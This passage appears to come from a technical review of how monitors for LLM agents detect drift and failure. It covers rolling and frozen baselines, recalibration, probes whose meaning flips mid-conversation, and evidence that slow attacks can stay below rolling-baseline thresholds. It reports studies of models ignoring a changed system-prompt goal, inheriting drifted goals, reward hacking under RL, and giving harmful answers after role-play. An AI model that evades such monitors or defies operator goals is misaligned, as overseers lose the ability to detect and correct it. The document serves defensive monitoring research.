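| 500 | 14.8% | 13.5% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 36.9% | 22.7% |
| 2,000 | 29.8% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 22.7% |
| 4,000 | 49.8% | 48.5% | 72.2% | 22.7% |

The frozen monitor raises an alarm after about 1,300 calls. If failures are evenly spread, the rolling monitor never raises one, even when half of all calls fail. If failures are randomly timed, it would raise an occasional alarm, but hardly more often than for a healthy agent.

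The gap between the latest calls and the rolling baseline stays constant because both rise together. If the rate rises by a per call, the window holds n₁ calls and the baseline holds the n₀ calls before it, then

gap = a × (n₀ + n₁) / 2

Here the gap is 0.01 percentage points × 125, or 1.25 points. The standard deviation of the difference is at least 4.7 points, so the failure rate would have to rise more than eleven times as fast for the average gap to reach three standard deviations.

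Helm and colleagues prove that once a sudden, lasting shift has filled the whole rolling baseline, the chance of an alarm returns to its healthy level. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same weakness. It can accumulate evidence while the change enters the baseline, but if the change is so slow that its gap from the baseline stays below the amount the CUSUM subtracts at each step, almost nothing accumulates.

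They also simulated an agent that began answering other agents' questions with a meaningless phrase. When the share of such answers rose to 75% within 10 steps, the rolling monitor raised several alarms. When the same rise took 800 steps, the group's behaviour stayed mostly within the monitor's limits, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and did not recover. The method calculated each step's summary number partly from later steps, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method would work during a live run.

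Fernandez compared a frozen baseline with an anomaly detector that measured recent tool use against the agent's own history. As the agent's behaviour drifted, the history filled with the new behaviour. In the scenario with fewer safe tools, the detector's score peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 by the end of the 300-step simulation. The fall is consistent with drift contaminating the baseline, but the result comes from one random seed. Part of the fall could be noise, since the peak of a fluctuating score is usually higher than its final value.

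The frozen score in that simulation ended at 0.217, below the rolling one. The two scores use different formulas, so their levels are weak evidence of which monitor is better. Fernandez expects the rolling score to approach zero over a longer run, but reports only the frozen score for the 1,000-step version. The frozen monitor was slow, reaching its threshold of 0.20 about 200 steps after the drift began. It had already scored about 0.15 during the healthy opening, and Fernandez gives no false-alarm rate for the threshold.

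A monitor can try to protect a rolling baseline by leaving out suspicious data. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, which adds a window to its history only if the window passes its checks. This keeps out sudden faults, but a slow decline can pass the checks every time. It also makes the threshold harder to set, because one wrongly rejected window changes the history for all later ones. The monitor missed its 5% target for false alarms when calibrated on separate windows, but met it when calibrated on whole histories.

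Using a frozen and a rolling baseline together is more informative than using either alone. If only the frozen monitor raises an alarm, the agent has probably changed slowly, and someone has to find out whether the change is harmful. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and also detect every slow attack. They have proved that a slow attack can go undetected, but only for rolling baselines and under assumptions that include a sufficient number of hostile agents.

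### Using a baseline on another model

Dubey trained a monitor on healthy runs of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and used it on a Llama model with 8 billion. The tasks, tools and injected failures followed the same plan for both models.

| Baseline for monitoring the Llama model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Healthy Qwen runs | 0.527 |
| Healthy Llama runs | 0.885 |

An AUROC of 0.527 is close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. The Qwen baseline also caused the false alarms mentioned earlier, on 75% of healthy runs. Changing the threshold would have reduced the false alarms but could not have improved the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A likely explanation is that the monitor had learned to predict Qwen's next step, so Llama's ordinary behaviour looked surprising whether or not the run was failing.

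The evidence from other pairs is less clear. Moving the monitor from the Qwen model to a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model also gave chance-level results, but recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556, so the smaller model's failures may be hard to detect. Dubey concludes from the AFTraj-2K results that the ranking carried over to other agents while the threshold did not. However, most of those failed runs ended soon after the onset, so a better threshold might not have helped much.

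What counts as normal depends on an agent's settings as well as its model. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Dubey's monitor was normally used on agents at a temperature of 0.2. For runs at 0.9, he built a new baseline from healthy runs at the same temperature, but the monitor still raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs. The sample appears to have contained only 25 healthy runs, in which case the true rate could be from about 18% to 57%. In another comparison at 0.9, the monitor flagged 6 of 38 healthy runs, or 16%. Both rates are far above the usual target of 5%, so matching the temperature was not enough to keep false alarms low.

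Written checks on results were easier to transfer. On 120 tasks with the Llama model, Dubey's checks on reported totals and required calls, used unchanged, caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%.

### Separate baselines for tools, phases and positions

Using a single baseline failure rate for all calls can cause false alarms even when nothing about the model has changed. Suppose that 2% of a healthy agent's file reads fail and 26% of its test runs do. If two-thirds of its calls are file reads and the rest are test runs, 10% of all calls fail. When the agent finishes writing code and test runs make up 80% of its calls, the overall failure rate rises to 21%. A monitor with a 10% baseline would eventually raise an alarm, although both tools are working normally.

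The opposite error is also possible. If the agent only reads files and 10% of the reads fail, the overall failure rate looks normal even though reads are failing five times as often as usual.

A *conditioned baseline* compares each observation with healthy observations from similar circumstances. In a CUSUM, the evidence from one step becomes

ln(p₁(Z_t | c_t) / p₀(Z_t | c_t))

where c_t describes the circumstances, such as the tool, the phase of the task or the position in the run. A failed file read then adds more evidence than a failed test. Conditioning on position means comparing step 300 with step 300 of earlier healthy runs, which allows for signals that normally change as a run gets longer.

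*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows what can happen without conditioning. Its text-similarity safety check used a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies during calibration. By the formula used earlier, this puts the false-alarm rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence, but only for the original kind of task. When the wording of the requests and the format of the source material changed, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model and 35.9% from another.

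Conditioning a baseline on the agent's circumstances can hide a failure that changes those circumstances. An agent that has misunderstood a program may spend 200 steps debugging it. If 40% of calls normally fail during debugging, those steps look ordinary, so the monitor should also track how long the agent spends debugging.

### How much healthy data a baseline needs

Estimating a 10% failure rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 380 independent calls. The first 50 calls of a run narrow it only to within about eight points. Five tools and three phases make 15 combinations, so estimating the rate for each one to within three points takes about 5,800 calls, or 15 healthy runs of 400 steps. This assumes calls are spread evenly across the combinations, and rarely used tools would take far longer.

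For a rarely used tool, the designer can combine its own record with the overall rate:

estimated rate = (k + m × p) / (n + m)

Here the tool failed k times in n calls, p is the overall failure rate, and m sets how much weight p receives. If p is 10% and m is 50, a tool with no failures in 20 calls gets an estimate of 7.1%. As calls accumulate, the estimate depends more on the tool's own record.

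The threshold depends on the number of runs, not steps. If the designer sets it at the highest score reached in n healthy runs, a new healthy run exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), provided all the runs come from the same distribution. A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 healthy runs, and 1% requires 99. These rates are averages over many possible baselines. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. Dubey requires at least 15 runs for a baseline.

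*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also sets thresholds for activation monitors from the highest scores in healthy cases, and trains the monitor on separate data. Because one threshold covers the whole run, each tool or phase can have its own baseline without a separate set of complete runs.

How the designer divides the healthy data can also change which agents a monitor flags. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) showed this in a simulation of 17 agents for financial companies. The study used one random seed, and artificial vectors stood in for records of the agents' reasoning. For the highest-risk agents, the monitor compared the average of 500 baseline records with the average of the latest 100.

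A common way to set such a threshold is to split the 500 records in half and measure how far apart the two averages are. This underestimates the normal difference, because the variance of a difference between averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂:

- Two halves of 250 give 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008.
- The comparison in use gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, which is 50% more.

The half-split threshold triggered alarms for about 90% of healthy high-risk agents instead of the intended 5%. For the lowest-risk agents, which had only 50 baseline records, the same method set the threshold too high, and one agent whose behaviour had drifted triggered only a mild warning.

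Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected this sample-size error by repeatedly drawing samples from the healthy data in the sizes used during monitoring, such as 500 and 100. The corrected monitor flagged all seven drifted agents and none of the ten healthy ones. The simulated drift was large and therefore easy to detect, but the sample-size error would also affect real data.

### When to recalibrate

Dubey recommends collecting the baseline under the exact conditions of use, including the temperature, tools and response times. Since his monitor trains in seconds, most of the work of recalibrating is collecting new healthy runs and checking their outcomes.

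Narayanan and Nagaraj propose strict rules for updates. When the model changes, the operator suspends the agent, discards the baseline and the recent data, and builds a new baseline from validation runs. The agent is also suspended when the prompt changes, until someone has reviewed the new prompt. To detect unannounced changes, the program compares a fingerprint of the prompt with the approved one and regularly checks the model's version. They did not test these rules in the simulation.

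A change to the monitor itself also calls for a new threshold. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), six models decided when to offer help, and the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold between them. An alarm can also be a reason to recalibrate. Xie argues that when a detector finds the system has entered a new regime, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them.

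However, starting from scratch can waste useful data. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 434 recorded runs of robots controlled by models that follow written instructions. Each test switched to a new task and model version with no signal to the monitors. A monitor left unchanged had an average AUROC of 0.62 on the original task and 0.54 after the switch. Refitting it entirely on the new runs gave 0.61, while updating only its last layer after each outcome gave 0.66.

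In the first ten runs after the switch, the updated monitor ranked failures no better than the frozen one, but in runs 21 to 30 its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the frozen one. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the updated monitor did worse, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.62. The researchers used old recordings of robots, so the figures may not apply to agents that write code or browse the web.

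Recalibration can also make a gradual loss of quality look normal. If the operator compares each version only with the one before, ten updates that each add one percentage point to the failure rate can raise it from 10% to 20% without an obvious jump. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) recommends tracking changes from both the previous version and a stable reference. An operator could run every new version on the same tasks and check the outcomes before accepting its behaviour as the new baseline.

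### Recalibrating on failing runs

The greatest risk is that the new "healthy" data contain failures. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of recent runs exceed it, without checking their outcomes. If 10% of the recent runs failed, the monitor can catch at most half of the failures, even if every failing run scores higher than every healthy one. More generally, if a share f of runs fails and the threshold flags a smaller share r, the monitor can catch at most r/f of the failures.

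Jadhav and colleagues measured this effect in a robot simulation. Their rule raised the threshold after an alarm and lowered it slightly when there was none, aiming for alarms on 10% of the runs it used. They compared updating after every run with updating only after successful ones:

| Runs used to update the threshold | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 29% | 0.5% |
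| Successful runs only | 94% | 8.2% |

The figures in the first row imply that about a third of the runs failed. An alarm on 10% of all runs could therefore catch at most about 30% of the failures, and the monitor came close to that limit. Its false-alarm rate looked excellent because its threshold was far too high.

The same problem affects safety classifiers after a model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes that detect harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target, and the probes then caught 35% to 72% of harmful prompts, depending on the test. An operator without labels can instead choose the threshold that flags the same share of traffic as before the update. This worked when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, but the probes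 caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts if that share had risen to 5%, and 4% to 7% if it had risen to 25%.

Recalibration data should come from runs confirmed as successful by a check independent of the monitor, such as hidden tests. If the monitor stops every run it flags, nobody learns whether those runs would have succeeded. The remaining successful runs all have low scores, and a threshold based on them would be too strict. An operator can avoid this by letting a small random sample of flagged runs continue in an isolated environment and recording how they end.

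## What drifts during a long run

An agent's signals can change between step 10 and step 300 even though the model's weights normally stay fixed during a run. But the prompt gets longer with every tool call, and the model computes each new token from it. The growing text can change four things, and a monitor that tracks only one of them may miss changes in the others.

| What changes | Definition | Example |
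|---|---|---|
| The input | The distribution of what the agent reads, such as instructions, documents and tool results | An agent finishes writing code and starts running tests |
| The activations | The distribution of the model's internal numbers, even for the same kind of text | The same sentence produces different activations at token 50 and token 5,000 |
| The behaviour | The distribution of the agent's actions in a given situation | An agent told to maximise profit starts buying low-emission stocks |
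| The meaning of a score | The chance that a property is present, given the score of a probe trained to detect it | High scores for "factual" start to mark false statements |

### New instructions and new material

Input changes are the easiest kind of drift to explain. An agent's failure rate rises when it moves from reading files to running tests, as in the earlier example. An input change can also reverse which behaviour counts as healthy.

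In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio in which raising profit conflicted with reducing emissions. For the first 15 steps, the goal in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) was to maximise profit. The researchers then changed that goal to reducing emissions, without announcing the change in a new message, and let the same model continue for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models reliably switched goals at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the thinking version of Claude usually switched.

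A monitor comparing the last 10 steps with the first 15 would have raised an alarm for the models that followed the new instructions but not for those that ignored them. The program running the agent can log, alongside the signals, exactly when someone changes the agent's instructions, tools or documents. The monitor can then take these changes into account without having to infer them.

### Activations depend on position

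A signal is *stationary* if its distribution stays the same over time and the correlation between two observations depends only on how far apart they are. Many detector calculations assume that healthy signals are at least roughly stationary, but a language model's activations are not.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured the activations of two pretrained models on samples from the Pile, a public collection of text. They found three departures from stationarity or independence:

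- The intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position in the text. This is roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe the activations at one position across many texts.
- The correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart depended on where in the text they were.
- The activations of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current one.

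An artificial signal built to be stationary had a nearly constant dimension, and its correlations hardly depended on position. By chance, 500 random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would capture about an eighth of the variance of a random vector, which is far below the 80%.

A likely reason for the rising dimension is that later tokens have more context. The first words of a document give little information about it, but by token 500 the activations may reflect the topic, the style and what has happened so far. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found related evidence using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In two models, features persisted across more tokens in natural documents than in shuffled ones.

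Activations from the start of a run are therefore a poor baseline for monitoring later steps. Successive tokens are also correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tokens. If the correlation between neighbouring scores were 0.8 and faded geometrically with distance, an average over 100 tokens would be about as precise as one over 11 independent tokens. Both studies used ordinary text, so these effects may differ in size in an agent's logs, which alternate between the model's writing and tool output.

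### Movement away from the assistant persona

The topic of a conversation also affects activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) as they played characters from a list of 275, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it answers normally minus its average activation when it plays these characters. Projecting an activation onto this axis measures how close the model is to its default persona.

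Other language models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The tested models drifted only slightly from their default persona in coding and writing conversations, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern was the same for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

This movement looks more like a response to the user's latest message than a slow accumulation. An embedding of that message (a list of numbers representing its meaning) explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The user's message depends on the conversation so far, so the history still matters indirectly.

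Distance from the default persona is a risk factor for harmful behaviour, but not a failure in itself. Lu and colleagues had models play a character for one turn and then sent them a harmful request. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, so it explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default persona, but those playing the demon gave more harmful answers. In two of the models, keeping activations within the normal range on the axis reduced harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall benchmark performance. Position on the axis therefore seems to influence behaviour as well as correlate with it.

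These results provide little evidence about long agent runs. The coding conversations had at most 15 turns, and the simulated users asked for help rather than having the model use tools for hundreds of steps.

In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) measured activations in 200 conversations among ten agents, all using Qwen3-8B, totalling 14,832 turns. For each turn, they computed the cosine similarity between the agent's activations and directions representing its task, its role and the current shared state, where 1 means full alignment and 0 means none. GPT-5.5 labelled each turn as coherent or drifted. Similarity averaged about 0.80 in coherent turns and 0.43 in drifted ones, and the drop was nearly the same for all three directions.

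The gap is large, but the similarity and the label describe the same turn, so it doesn't show that activations change before behaviour does. An agent writing about something other than its task would probably have activations unlike those for the task description. The model does appear to use the task, role and state directions, since removing them from the activations reduced performance by 7.2 points, compared with 0.8 for an equal number of random directions.

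The three similarities correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.78, which Pramanik and colleagues interpret as a sign that one kind of drift predicts the others. If they calculated these correlations over all turns together, the shared drop from 0.80 to 0.43 could produce much of the correlation by itself. A monitor should therefore not treat the three similarities as independent evidence.

### When a probe's score changes its meaning

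The relationship between a probe's score and the property it detects can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured how well it worked with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

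Here φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over all questions q. The margin is positive if the probe generally gives higher scores to the factual answers, and negative if it generally gives them lower scores.

The margin became negative after a short exchange in which the user declared "opposite day" and asked for false answers. To make the probe more robust, the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data. They then replayed two conversations that other models or people had written. One was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

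For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions related to the conversation, it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
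| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe seems to have tracked which answer fitted the model's current role, rather than which was true. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore favour role-playing as an explanation over a lasting change in what the model knows.

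The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so a probe tested on a small model could look more stable than it would be on a larger one. The experiments used only a few conversations, some chosen to be dramatic, and did not include agents with tools. An agent that spends 200 steps working from a false idea about a program might show the same effect, but this has not been tested.

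A probe's scores can reverse without changing their overall distribution. Suppose half of all statements are true, and the probe gives true ones a score of +2 and false ones −2. After a complete reversal, true statements score −2 and false ones +2. Half of the scores are still +2 and half −2, so neither a window average nor a CUSUM detects the change, although the AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because true statements now score lower than false ones.

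An operator could check the probe during a run by asking the model questions with known answers. The questions would have to be about the topic the agent is working on, because in both replayed conversations the probe would have seemed to still work if tested only on general science questions.

A new kind of input can also make a probe fail, even without a long conversation. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset to predict harmful answers from the reasoning of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. Its AUROC was 86.2% on a test set from the same source, but on another safety dataset, Aegis, it was 30.7%, which is worse than guessing.

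They then trained a second classifier on the path of the probe's scores during the reasoning, including their trend, their volatility and how close the last score was to the highest. It reached 80.2% on Aegis when trained on the original dataset and 93.3% when trained on Aegis. Reversing the probe's scores would have given only 69.3%, so the path contained additional information. Across all models and datasets, using the path added an average of 21.7 points in the 34 cases where the probe alone scored below 70%. The gains were largest where the probe was worst, partly because those cases had the most room to improve.

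The level at which the scores settled was the most useful feature of the path for predicting harmful answers, and these predictions improved gradually as the model reasoned. Volatility was the most useful feature for predicting errors in mathematics, and the classifier came close to its best performance after the first 5% of the reasoning.

Training can also change what a probe's scores mean, because it changes the model's weights. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a probe that suppressed cheating on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. On new training runs, however, the probe's scores were 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. Because this happened during training, it is a reason to retest a probe after a model update rather than evidence of drift within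 a deployed run.

### Mean, maximum and cumulative readings

The way a monitor combines a probe's scores can create drift of its own. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 tokens at 0.1, the next 50 at 0.9 and another 1,000 at 0.1.

| Reading | After the first 1,000 tokens | After the 50 high scores | After the last 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest token | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean so far | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
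| Maximum so far | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean loses sensitivity as a run gets longer, while the maximum still reflects an early spike. The maximum over the whole response is available only at the end, but a monitor can calculate the *cumulative maximum* in the last row during a run because it uses only the tokens so far.

The cumulative maximum score tends to rise even in a healthy run, because each new token is another chance for a high score. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean after 100 tokens, 3.2 after 1,000 and 3.9 after 10,000. A threshold set on short responses would therefore cause more false alarms on long ones.

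Chrabąszcz and colleagues reduce the problem of scores that never fall. Their probe converts the activations into many internal values and takes the cumulative maximum of each. A learned output layer then turns these maximums into a score, which can go down as well as up. The scores were stable over time.

In the comparison reported earlier, the newest token did worse than both the mean and the maximum for all 28 combinations of model and training data, while the maximum beat the mean in only 18. The maximum also clearly separated harmful responses from harmless ones, with median scores of 0.80 and 0.005. Since the mean and the maximum differ little in accuracy, how each changes with length may be a better reason to choose between them for long runs.

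### Goals inherited from earlier steps

Behaviour can drift because a model continues patterns already in its context. Menon and colleagues measured this in their stock-trading simulation with

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

B_goal is the money invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_other is the money in stocks that work against it, and B_total is the whole budget. A score of 0 means all the money serves the goal, and 1 means all of it works against the goal. Uninvested money also raises the score, so an agent with half its budget in stocks that serve its goal and half in cash scores 0.25, even though it has bought nothing that conflicts with that goal.

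In one experiment, each model was told to maximise profit but received messages that pushed it towards lower emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero drift. The other models were then given the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued it for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

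Each test used ten random seeds, but the 30-step history came from a single run, so a different history might have given different results. The effect of an inherited history was quite different in a second simulation, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room. The companies have also released newer models since the study.

A monitor that took its baseline from those first 30 steps would classify the continued wrong behaviour as normal and a correction as abnormal.

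Whether a monitor detects drift also depends on the signal it tracks. In another test, agents had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and 10 more steps before another model took over. Most of the newer models invested new money correctly but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. A monitor that tracked only new purchases would have reported a recovery while the portfolio as a whole was still drifting.

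A short test before deployment may not reveal which models are prone to drift. When the system prompt and a user message gave contradictory goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than any model except GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, but it still drifted in several of the longer tests.

### A missing goal and an ignored one

An agent may abandon its goal because the goal is no longer in its prompt, for example after a program has shortened the history. A monitor can detect this by searching the prompt for the goal. An agent may also fail to act on a goal that is still in its prompt, and detecting that requires comparing its actions with the goal.

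Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to separate two kinds of drift in an agent playing interactive games. In *commitment drift*, the goal is absent from later prompts. In *binding drift*, the goal and the object it concerns are both present, but the model fails to connect them, so an agent whose goal is to press the red switch might press another one.

Arjmandi's agent normally stored its plan outside the model, where ordinary program code tracked it. Removing this store raised the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan from 0.00 to 1.00. The result comes from one game with three runs per condition, and only two of the runs without the store could be scored. In those runs, the program calculated a reference plan in the background but never showed it to the agent, which could hardly have followed it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents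 lose goals they once had.

The experiment also gives no example of binding drift. Binding errors stayed at 0.00 even after Arjmandi removed the part meant to prevent them, because the program's code still checked which object each action hit. None of the 52 runs completed a level, so it is unclear whether following the plan would have helped. The distinction is useful, but the study demonstrates only one side of it, and does so artificially.

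*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models can ignore information in their prompts. The paper defines *state drift* as acting on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact when the current version is in the prompt. For example, an agent may read that a project's budget has been cut but keep using a staffing plan based on the old budget.

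Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long conversations, with all the necessary evidence in the prompt. It got 36 wrong. Judge models from two families agreed that 16 of these errors were state drift, which is 44% of the errors (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%) and 5% of all questions. Human annotators attributed fewer errors to drift than the judges did, so 16 is best read as an upper limit. Drift accounted for 10 of the 14 errors on questions that combined several sessions, but only 2 of the 8 on questions about a single updated fact.

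A monitor may be unable to detect this from action records alone, as with the plausible but wrong numbers that Dubey describes, and would need its own record of the current facts. Such a record can also help the agent. On a new benchmark of 234 scenarios, DeepSeek's accuracy was 36.3% with a memory method that tracked which facts were still valid, compared with 20.5% with the best of the other methods.

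### The Agent Drift simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. These much-quoted figures are projections from 847 simulated workflows, not measurements of deployed agents. The simulation modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and its settings also determined which results counted as correct.

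Rath measures drift with the Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures, including consistency of responses, tool use and agreement between agents. The index compares the latest 50 interactions with the first 20. The fall in success comes from comparing workflows that scored below 0.70 on the index with those above 0.85.

This comparison is partly circular. The paper reports that drifted workflows need about three times as many human interventions as stable ones, but the index already includes how often a person has to intervene. Workflows with more interventions therefore score lower by definition, and some difference would appear even if the index predicted nothing else. The simulation can help researchers decide what to measure, but its figure of 73 interactions doesn't show when a real agent needs a new baseline.

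## Telling drift from failure

A drift detector compares an agent's current signals with its past ones, but an operator wants to know whether the agent's work will be wrong. Drift and failure can each occur without the other.

| | The run succeeds | The run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Signals stay the same** | A healthy run in Dubey's data, with a score far below the alarm threshold | An agent in Dubey's data that invented a figure while its score stayed flat |
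| **Signals drift** | The agents that Helm and colleagues simulated, which set off a frozen baseline by learning new answers | An agent in Dubey's data that got stuck in a loop and crossed the threshold one step after the onset |

The operator needs to know whether the agent is failing (the columns of this table), but the detector only detects whether its signals have changed (the rows). A more sensitive detector would still miss the invented figure, because the signals it monitors did not change, and it would raise more false alarms about agents that are only learning.

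The case for early warning has four premises:

1. The failure has an onset some steps before the outcome.
2. The monitored signal responds to the onset.
3. The response differs from ordinary drift.
4. Enough steps remain after the alarm for someone to act.

A useful warning is possible only if all four conditions hold for the same failure. If each held for 80% of failures, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 41%.

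### Is there an onset before the outcome?

Some failures may not be detectable before the last step. Dubey ran agents 30 times at a temperature of 0.9 without injecting any faults, and 11 runs failed. Seven of these stopped with an empty last step or a tool call where the answer should have been. A check of the last step caught all seven, but only once the run was over. Of the other four failed runs, three reported invented counts and one gave an answer that the retrieved material did not support.

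A run can be failing from its first step, for example because the model can't do the task, and then there is no change to detect. Drift detection is better suited to failures that begin partway through a run, such as when an agent misreads a file and builds on the mistake. These failures may look more common in test collections than they are in practice, because researchers often create them by injecting a fault into a healthy run.

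### Does the signal respond?

Dubey's statistical monitor caught only one of the three invented counts. Its AUROC on this set of runs was 0.31 to 0.42, so it usually scored failing runs lower than healthy ones.

Signals that examine the content of tool results detect more failures. Dubey added nine such signals, including a flag for off-topic search results. In the best arrangement, detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% across 313 runs. Slow changes of goal remained hard to detect. The main monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes in four of five datasets, but every monitor that looked for surprising steps missed the slow ones.

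### Şenol's 100-turn dialogues

Ali Şenol's *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested whether signals of answer quality change when a model starts to fail in a long conversation. The model had to track a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the contents of laboratory containers or a chain of project milestones. Each of the 100 turns described new events and asked one question, and a program calculated the exact answer.

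Questions in long dialogues may get harder, which could make a model look like it is failing. Şenol therefore defined 12 levels of difficulty and used single questions to find suitable levels for each model. Each of the three models then received 30 dialogues, 12 with constant difficulty and 18 with difficulty that changed on a schedule. Every dialogue ran in two versions. In one, the model saw the whole transcript, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the current turn and a correct summary of the task's state, written by the program.

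| Model | Full transcript, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Accuracy with the full transcript fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. Harder questions did not cause the drop. Even in dialogues that stayed easy throughout, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full transcript, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

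An operator normally can't measure accuracy, so Şenol also tracked three signals that an operator can measure without knowing the right answer. Consistency is how often the answers in three replies to the same prompt agree. Coherence is high when neighbouring steps of the reasoning don't contradict each other. Stability is how similar the wording of the three replies is. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on all three signals.

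| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability improved. Consistency fell, but mostly after accuracy had already collapsed, and between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved. A likely explanation is that a model can reason well from a wrong starting point. If it records 30 crates in a warehouse that holds 40, its later answers can all follow from 30 and agree with one another.

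The early collapse also left no healthy period for a baseline. The main monitor averaged over 20 turns, and most of the accuracy had been lost by the time that window was full. Other dialogues couldn't supply the baseline either, because the constant-difficulty dialogues meant to define normal behaviour also collapsed. When the detectors monitored accuracy itself, most of their settings had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. With the other signals, they caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

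The dialogues with the correct summary were a fairer test of the monitors, because accuracy in them fell only when the questions got harder. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on average accuracy detected 6 of 18 scheduled changes with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A threshold on coherence detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues in which nothing had changed. Coherence therefore did seem to respond to the changes in Gemma, despite the false alarms.

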